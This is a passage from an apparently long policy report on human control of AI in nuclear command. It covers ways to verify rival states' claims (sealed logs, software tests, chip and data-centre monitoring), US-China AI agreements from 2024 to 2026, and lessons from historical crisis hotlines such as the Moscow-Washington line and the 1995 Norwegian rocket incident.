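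Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about checking the largest training projects. They argue that a state project to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This argument depends on the project needing a huge, dedicated site, so it applies little to nuclear command, where a program that classifies radar returns does not need one.

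Governments that want rivals to believe them could make their systems easier to tell apart, as the rocket example suggests. They could run warning software on separate computers, in a separate room, with no cable to the launch network.

### Exercises, tests and inspections

Several ways of checking already exist for other weapons, but most of those designed for AI are still research proposals.

| Method | What it also reveals | How a government could cheat | Status in December 2026 |
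|---|---|---|---|
| Observed exercises | Procedures and reaction times | Act differently when nobody is watching | Exists for conventional forces |
| Tests on agreed data | Some of the software's error rates | Submit different software from the version in use | Technically possible, but a proposal for rival militaries |
| Restricted inspection | The layout of a site | Change the system after inspectors leave | Exists for nuclear materials and weapons, not for military AI |
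| Sealed logs | When events happen and how often | Leave events out or stage them | Research proposal using standard cryptography |
| Hardware monitoring | Where chips are or how much they work | Use other chips or tamper with the monitor | Mostly research, though simple location checks are close to use |
| National intelligence | Only what spies and satellites find anyway | Hide equipment or spread it out | Exists |

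The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, already provides for foreign observers at exercises. A government could apply the idea to missile warning by giving its officers a simulated false alarm while observers watch whether they compare satellite and radar data before reporting it. Observers would see that the crew knows the procedure, but not whether a tired crew follows it at night. They might also learn how long the check takes, which would be useful to an attacker.

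The two governments could test their software on agreed data without opening the warning centre. They might choose recordings of past space launches, run each program on them and share only the scores. A government could cheat by submitting a special version or by training its software on the test recordings. Even an honest test needs a lot of data. If a program makes no errors in 300 independent cases, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error.

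Inspectors can also use instruments that reveal only a single fact. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that no comparable physical test could reveal harmful behaviour by AI in advance. They are right about a model's behaviour, but some claims about AI concern physical equipment. Inspectors could check that no cable runs from the warning computers to the launch network while everything else in the room stays covered. The host could still connect the two later, or have a second system elsewhere.

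Governments have also limited the damage from inspections by other means. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period, partly because American and Soviet officials worried that inspectors would study other weapons, according to Vaynman and Volpe.

### Logs sealed by cryptography

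If inspectors cannot show in advance that a weapon will stay under human control, they may still be able to check afterwards whether it did. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to do this for remotely operated weapons. Each time an operator orders an attack, the console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The state keeps this record. A separate device calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.

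Inspectors regularly collect codes computed from the attack records, and months later they can ask for the full record of a specific attack. If that record produces the same code, nobody has altered it since the attack. A second device on the weapon records when the weapon fired, so inspectors can confirm that the operator's command came first. Altmann estimates that the extra cost would be negligible, but says the system still needs development and a systematic study of how to cheat it.

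A warning centre could keep similar records of how its officers handle alarms. If the centre passed on 5% of alarms without the required human check, inspectors who examined 50 records at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one violation, and the state could keep the other records secret. But this works only if the centre records every alarm. Even then, the records could show that an officer pressed a button before a report went out, but not that the officer had thought about the alarm.

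Gubrud and Altmann expect that a thief who stole the codes would learn nothing useful. This may be too optimistic for a warning centre, because each code is timestamped, so the list would show how often the centre has alarms. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes in a voluntary arrangement before any treaty exists. An intermediary could also hide the times from the rival.

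The same kind of code could identify software. If a government sealed the version that passed a test, an inspector could later check whether a given copy matched it, without reading the software. A match would not prove that the warning centre was running that copy.

### Monitoring chips and finding data centres

Much recent research is on how to verify what AI chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, from currently deployable to speculative. Physical inspection and rough monitoring of power use are ready. Meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research, although they are among the mechanisms a treaty would need most. Chipmakers might take 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and wide deployment could take another four years.

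Programs that infer a computer's task from its power use and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise it. Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested these programs against deliberate disguise.

Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, unlike on-site inspections, which are established and invasive. Location checks could suit a commercial data centre, but a military would be very unlikely to let a rival time signals to the computers in its nuclear command.

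Other proposals deal with mistrust of the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting monitoring devices inside military systems. A government could switch off the verification at any moment, but the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it and each could respond to a shutdown by doing the same.

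These tools would help most with checking compliance with limits on how much computing power a country uses to train AI. For nuclear command, how people use the AI's output matters more, and a meter on a chip cannot show whether an officer questioned that output.

A state can use its own intelligence to check a rival's statements without the rival's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so an intelligence service could find more. But as dangerous systems require less computing power, detecting hidden sites becomes impractical sooner than the other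 parts of verification.

Intelligence services can also watch what a rival's forces do. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. They acknowledge that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That delay may be acceptable for a drone that flies too close to a ship, but not for an automated nuclear launch.

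A government could break its claim that a human decides into parts that others can check, since no single method could confirm the whole claim. Inspectors could examine the wiring, observers could watch officers question a false alarm in an exercise, and sealed logs could show whether officers also question alarms during routine duty. None of these checks would detect a secret second system, so the rival would still need its own intelligence.

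### The Joint Verification Experiment and Open Skies

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American government later doubted that distant seismic stations could verify the limit. That doubt led to the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, in which the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Scientists filtered the signal to protect Soviet secrets. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

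Rivals could copy this approach by choosing one measurement, such as an error rate on agreed data, and trying it out before they negotiate any commitment. But unlike the size of a past explosion, a military's software can change the day after it is measured.

The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues describe how it limited the sensors and let the observed country inspect the aircraft before each flight or supply its own. These rules controlled what the cameras could record, but not where the aircraft could fly or how governments would use the pictures.

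The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and said Russia appeared to be using images from treaty flights to plan attacks on infrastructure. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images of its territory to Washington, and left in December 2021 after failing to get the assurances it wanted. The treaty continued among the other members, but no longer included the two largest nuclear powers.

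The United States had its own satellites, so it gave up less information than many of its allies would have. Access is more likely to last if both sides would miss it. It also depends on political relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine. Any arrangement for checking AI could stop in the same way, just when a rival most wants reassurance. The two governments should therefore agree in advance that a cancelled visit does not by itself mean an attack is coming.

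### Obstacles inside governments

Even if engineers find a safe way to check a statement, the law may forbid it. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and requires a formal agreement to share it with another country. The 1994 agreement under which American and Russian laboratories discussed warhead safety covered only unclassified information.

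Warning software mostly falls under the general rules on military secrets. Under these rules, American officials may classify a collection of public facts if together they reveal something new. A negotiator could therefore get approval for every sentence of a disclosure and then learn that the whole document is secret. Several agencies may also have to agree, since the agency that classified a fact normally controls its release. Having them approve the complete disclosure early, including the exact level of detail, would help.

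Military secrecy would remain a problem even without these laws. Officers who run a warning centre gain little personally from reassuring a rival, but they may get the blame if a disclosure helps an attacker. So political leaders will probably have to order the disclosure and take responsibility for it.

Inspections can also expose companies' secrets. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would use visits to civilian nuclear plants for industrial espionage, and the chemical industry later pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Vaynman and Volpe cite both cases, and in both the governments still accepted inspections. With AI, a defence ministry may be using a model whose code it has no right to show anyone. It could include a right to limited inspection in the purchase contract, since the supplier will have less reason to agree after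 the sale.

A government that fears looking weak may refuse a check it would otherwise accept. If rivals overestimate its AI, an accurate test would make it less able to deter them. Officials seldom give this as their reason. Altmann writes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. In 1999, the US Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Academies published detailed studies of the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still has not ratified the treaty. Before paying for better verification technology, a government should ask its rival which result would change the rival's mind.

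### When an unverifiable statement is worth having

A rival learns nothing at first from a statement that a liar could make just as easily. The statement can still be useful if it affects what people do later. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. But those weapons offer little military advantage, and their victims' injuries are evidence of a violation.

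Agreements without inspections have a worse record when cheating is valuable and easy to hide. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, also had no verification provisions, but American officials were confident that their own intelligence would notice a violation. Automated nuclear command looks more like the biological case because a rival could conceal it, although a state has much less to gain from a machine that might start a war by mistake.

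A specific statement is more useful than a general one, even if nobody can check it yet. "Humans remain in control" is compatible with almost any system. If a state instead says "Two officers compare the satellite and radar data before they report an attack", engineers have a rule to design for, a rival's intelligence service knows what to look for, and one defector or leaked manual could prove the statement false.

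The recipient should then ask what would happen if it acted on the statement and the statement was false. The Chinese-American statement of 2024 on human control passes this test as long as neither country relaxes its own precautions because of it. A promise that a rival's software can never launch a missile by itself would fail if the recipient stopped preparing for accidents because of it. In a crisis, a government may have to decide whether to hold its fire because a rival says a launch was a malfunction. An unverifiable promise made years earlier would be a poor basis for that decision, but a long series of test results and sealed records that inspectors had checked could give the government some reason to believe the message.

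## Getting rival governments to agree

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' published accounts of these agreements do not always match, so anyone who wants to build on the agreements has to work out what the two sides actually accepted.

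### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Afterwards the American side wrote that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side wrote that it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

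In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge of human control over nuclear weapons. China partly did so that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House account, quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The Chinese summary made the same point.

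Biden and Xi did not mention software that warns of an attack or advises a commander, and they did not define human control. Officials might have settled these details in arms control talks, but China had suspended the talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

In an October 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani noted that the United States and China had both updated their AI policies without mentioning nuclear decisions. They thought the two governments were unlikely to build on the Lima statement soon. They have been right about nuclear command so far, although the two governments were discussing AI in general again within a year.

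### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The new talks began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Relations were tense at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists new American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

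The United States proposed the incident channel in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Under the proposal, the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this meeting the first dialogue on AI. It was the first of the new series, but American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva more than two years earlier.

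After the Washington summit, each government published a list of results. The White House wording below is as Lonergan quotes it, and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
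| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. On 29 September he signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

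The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government did not use the term in its own list, and its Foreign Ministry said only that China "respects the U.S. formulation" (quoted in *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

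The two terms could cause trouble later because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. An official who read the American text that way might conclude that a fault in an ordinary radar program was not an "SI incident" and did not need reporting. The two governments could prevent this by stating in one shared sentence that both terms cover any AI system.

The phrase "strategic stability" could also mislead. The Chinese list begins with an agreement to build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Chinese officials use the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade. The agreement is not a promise about nuclear forces, and the list's item on AI does not mention nuclear weapons or the armed forces.

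Neither government said which incidents the channel would cover. Berkowitz points out that the kinds of notification each side would send are also unclear. The agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, so Lonergan treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

The Chinese list also includes a separate agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This memorandum may matter more for nuclear command than the AI channel does, because Bessent and He are economic officials with no authority over missiles. If the two projects stay separate, a fault in military AI could go unreported because each office assumes the other will report it.

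### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the dialogue, whose purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him. He also expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries were still establishing the channel. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

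Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention military AI, the incident channel or the memorandum between the armed forces.

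Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both statements.

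These are different commitments. Suppose a drone chooses and attacks a lorry by itself during a battle that a general ordered. The attack would break the first version, because no person was involved in that decision, but not the second, because a person launched the operation. A missile warning program that reports a false attack to a president would break neither, since the president would still decide.

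The first version would also go well beyond American policy, which allows autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials, so the American government more likely meant the second. It is less clear what the Chinese government accepted, because Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on military AI. Until Chinese officials confirm one of the versions, planners should treat the agreement as an American account of what was said at the meeting.

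Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, which could count as the promised exchange because Bessent had presented their meeting as part of the dialogue. But neither his interview nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate session between officials, a comparison of testing methods or a working channel. On this evidence, the two governments have not shown that the exchange went beyond the leaders' discussion. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

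| Agreement | What it left out | What the two governments have done since |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Any joint text | No second round under Biden |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Early warning, decision support, a definition of human control | No published steps to apply it |
| Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Which incidents count, who staffs the channel, verification | Leaders discussed AI in November; no public sign that the channel works |
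| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military AI, in the Chinese account | Nothing announced by early December |

### What each government wants

The American government wants warnings from China without limits on its own AI. Two days before his September talks with Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen he again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

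An incident channel fits this position well, because it involves sharing information and imposes no restrictions. Bessent said that relations between the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". He also said that American companies must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

China wants recognition as an equal in governing AI and fewer restrictions on its access to technology. At the White House in September, Xi said China and the United States should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Earlier that year, China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them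 a major Western democracy. Roytburg argues that Xi's emphasis on human control lets China present itself as the responsible power.

China also has reasons to worry about military AI. In a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government warned that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible danger to both Communist Party rule and international security. Chinese officials might therefore regard a chatbot that spreads forbidden political material as a serious incident, while American officials would not. The two governments will need a list of examples to find out whether they mean the same thing by "serious incident".

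China finds the word "transparency" harder to accept. Mennesson and Harjani put its stockpile at about 600 nuclear warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States. A country with fewer weapons depends more on hiding them, so the same disclosure does it more harm. China has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. If an American negotiator asks both sides to reveal equal amounts, China may therefore see the request as unfair, even though it looks fair to the United States.

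### Chips, Taiwan and broken contacts

American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips affect talks about AI safety. Loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, remained the best one China could buy with a licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new limits to test the truce between the two countries.

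The limits give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that talk of AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". American officials, in turn, may suspect that China will offer cooperation on safety in return for chips. Bessent tried to separate the subjects by saying that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That is reasonable for nuclear command, where neither country would gain much from the other having an accident, but less convincing for targeting software, which works better on better chips.

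Disputes over Taiwan are a greater threat to the channel, because China has repeatedly cut off contacts in response to them. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island, China cancelled several regular talks between the two armed forces. Biden and Xi did not agree to resume military contacts until November 2023. China also suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in July 2024.

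Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen and asked the United States to avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence.

China treats contact as something the United States earns by good behaviour, while American officials tend to treat it as a safety measure that both countries need most when relations are bad. If the Chinese view prevails, the AI channel could close at the start of a crisis over Taiwan, when each government would be most likely to mistake a fault for an attack. The risk is smaller if the agreement creating the channel bars either government from suspending it over other disputes. China may refuse such a clause, but American planners would then at least know not to rely on the channel.

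### Russia and the wider agreements

The United States has no comparable dialogue on AI with Russia. Russia has also opposed most international texts on military AI, and no text has the support of all three powers.

The broadest American effort is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. It lists voluntary practices, such as testing systems and training the people who use them. The first version included a passage on human control of nuclear decisions, which the State Department dropped before opening the final version for endorsement in November 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China, Russia, India or Pakistan. Mennesson and Harjani write that the Trump administration has not withdrawn the declaration, but that its principles get little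 attention in Washington.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint that calls for human control over nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the final declaration.

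| Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | For | Did not oppose | Against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | Against | Did not support | Against |
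| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States has changed its position the most. Under Biden it wrote or supported such texts, and under Trump it has opposed or ignored them. In 2025 it voted against a successor to the broader resolution that it had supported a year earlier. China has been more consistent. It accepts general principles, especially at the United Nations, but has avoided texts drafted by the United States and its allies.

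Large majorities at the United Nations have had little influence on nuclear-armed states. These states seem to find it easier to make a commitment to a rival, or to announce one alone, than to accept one that a majority of states without nuclear weapons has voted for. A narrow agreement between two nuclear powers is therefore a more promising way to reduce the danger of a mistaken launch than another UN vote.

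The Lima statement could serve as a model for other pairs of rivals. India and Pakistan have more reason than most to copy it, because a missile fired by either would reach the other within minutes. They already exchange lists of nuclear facilities every year and notify each other of ballistic missile tests, so they could add a sentence on human control without creating a new institution. Russia would be harder to persuade, since its missile commander has not ruled out replacing humans later.

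### A habit of contact or costless words

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. They consider the exact wording of the September agreement less important than whether officials on each side learn whom to call and how the other government describes a problem. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on contact between officials and between the armed forces as an attempt to make stability last beyond the friendship of two leaders (quoted in ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the May summit with giving dialogue on AI a more pragmatic framework.

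Sceptics can point out that neither government has given up a weapon, opened a facility or accepted a check on its software under these agreements. A government planning to automate its nuclear forces could have made every one of these statements. Vague agreements could also create the false sense of security that Saltini and Pan fear.

The record so far supports the sceptics on what the agreements have achieved. The Lima statement has survived a change of American president and a trade war, but this proves little, because the statement requires neither government to take any action. The argument for a habit of contact is a forecast that cannot yet be tested, because the two governments have held only two rounds of talks, more than two years apart, under different presidents and with different officials.

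The sceptics' argument is weaker as a reason to stop the talks, which require little of either government. The Soviet and American governments also began with modest arrangements, like the 1963 hotline, before they agreed on anything more demanding. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and only then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with the alert system. This was probably easier to agree on, but the first alert may arrive before either government has any experience of checking what the other says.

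A negotiator preparing for the next meeting could ask for a few things that would show whether the two governments are serious:

- one text in both languages, with a shared definition of AI
- a named office on each side, and an officer from the armed forces in each
- the signed memorandum on military crisis communication, with AI faults included
- an extension of the Lima statement from the decision to use nuclear weapons to the warnings and advice that inform it

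The first two require little more than paperwork, so refusing them would be strong evidence that a government did not want a working channel. The last would be the hardest to get, because China would have to say something about its warning system for the first time, and the United States would have to explain to a rival what it means by the "critical" actions it has promised to keep under human control.

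## Reporting and handling an AI incident

The United States and China have not yet said who will staff their planned AI incident channel or what its messages will look like. Its designers can learn from other direct lines between rivals, which date back to 1963. Some have worked much better than others, though seldom because of their equipment.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The 1963 hotline linked teleprinters in Moscow and the Pentagon by a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The two governments decided against voice because leaders on the telephone would have depended on hurried interpreters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. A written message gave them time to read and think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated.

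The hotline between Washington and Moscow cut the time for a message between the two leaders from hours to minutes. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, they used it almost two dozen times, partly to explain movements of American ships in the Mediterranean that might have looked hostile. States would often use an AI incident channel in a similar way, to explain events that might look hostile.

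Since 2008 the hotline has carried email and voice over a fibre-optic link, and operators on both sides test it every hour, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline is for heads of government, so it is poorly suited to minor notices. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. Under the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centres exchange notices that other treaties require, such as warnings of missile launches, in agreed formats. Either side may also send a voluntary message as a sign of good will.

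The American centre always has a few officers on duty. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the centre has two backup sites and is linked to Russia by both satellites and undersea cables. The officers translate each incoming message immediately and send it to the agencies that need it. They exchange a test message with the Russian centre every two hours.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) point out in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that no senior official has to approve a routine notice, because the governments in effect authorised it when they agreed on the format. In 2022 the two centres exchanged about 2,070 notices under the New START treaty alone, or nearly six a day.

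That routine helped on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military line to Moscow as American forces were going on alert. Deputy secretary of state Richard Armitage used the centre to tell the Russian defence ministry that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, but he could send it because the line was open and officers were on duty at both ends.

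The American senators who first proposed the centres wanted them to do more, including hosting talks on nuclear doctrine and helping to manage incidents. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role. The two governments later agreed to widen it, and in 2013 they began using the centres for notices about cyber incidents. They could add AI incidents in the same way.

Most of the routine messages have since stopped. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and American officials expected Russia to send fewer than 10% as many notices in total as in 2019. In 2023 the two centres were still exchanging test messages and missile launch notices.

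### The line China often does not answer

The American and Chinese armed forces agreed in 2008 to set up the Defense Telephone Link, an encrypted line for calls between senior officials. To arrange a call, one side sends a written request with the names of both speakers, the reason and a proposed time. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), the caller normally gives 48 hours' notice but can skip this in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and either side may propose a stand-in, but the whole arrangement is voluntary.

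China has often refused or ignored American calls in a crisis. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists cases going back to 1999, when President Jiang Zemin would not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

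When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009, the US military called China on a crisis hotline. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser recalls in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 hotline agreement, says Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but promised to call back about anything sensitive and then did not. A successful test call is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in a crisis.

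Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's silence. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage the United States to take risks near China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Junior officers who talk to foreigners may face accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits for the top leaders to decide how to respond. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, and a quick conversation could spoil that chance.

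One call did succeed in the autumn of 2020, when China feared an American attack before the presidential election and the top American general, Mark Milley, used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. This suggests China may listen when it thinks an attack is imminent and wants to know whether the fear is justified. An American drone heading for a Chinese submarine could create the same situation. But the 2020 call is a single case, and the Pentagon had already learned through informal contacts between Chinese and American experts what China was worried about.

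| Channel | Who answers | Form | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Operators, on behalf of the two leaders | Text at first, now email and voice | Minutes at first, now moments |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Watch officers, day and night | Fixed formats, plus free text | Almost immediate, with a test every two hours |
| US-China Defense Telephone Link | Senior officials, after a written request | Voice or video | Up to 24 hours for a written reply |
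| India-Pakistan military hotline | The two directors general of military operations | Telephone | Depends on whether anyone calls |

In November 2026, American and Chinese officers discussed additional crisis channels at a two-day meeting in Washington, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later, the Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that divisions within the American government were slowing talks on the military memorandum promised in September.

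### A notice that did not reach the radar crew

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo to announce three scientific rocket launches, which could take place on any morning between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry named the rockets, listed where their stages would fall, and added that no reply was necessary.

When the largest rocket took off on 25 January, a Russian radar crew saw an object it could not identify above the Barents Sea. A missile launched from an American submarine there could have reached Russia in ten minutes, according to PBS Frontline's *a close call*.

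Nobody has established publicly what happened to the letter. It may have got lost between the foreign and defence ministries. Or someone may have filed it as a routine launch notice from a site that had already sent up more than 600 rockets, without realising that this rocket was much bigger.

President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. But Pavel Podvig told Russia Matters in *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the alarm probably did not reach Yeltsin, and he rated the danger at 3 out of 10. This fits his finding that Soviet procedures did not call for a launch in response to a single missile. By both accounts, the radar crew lacked information that Norway had sent five weeks earlier.

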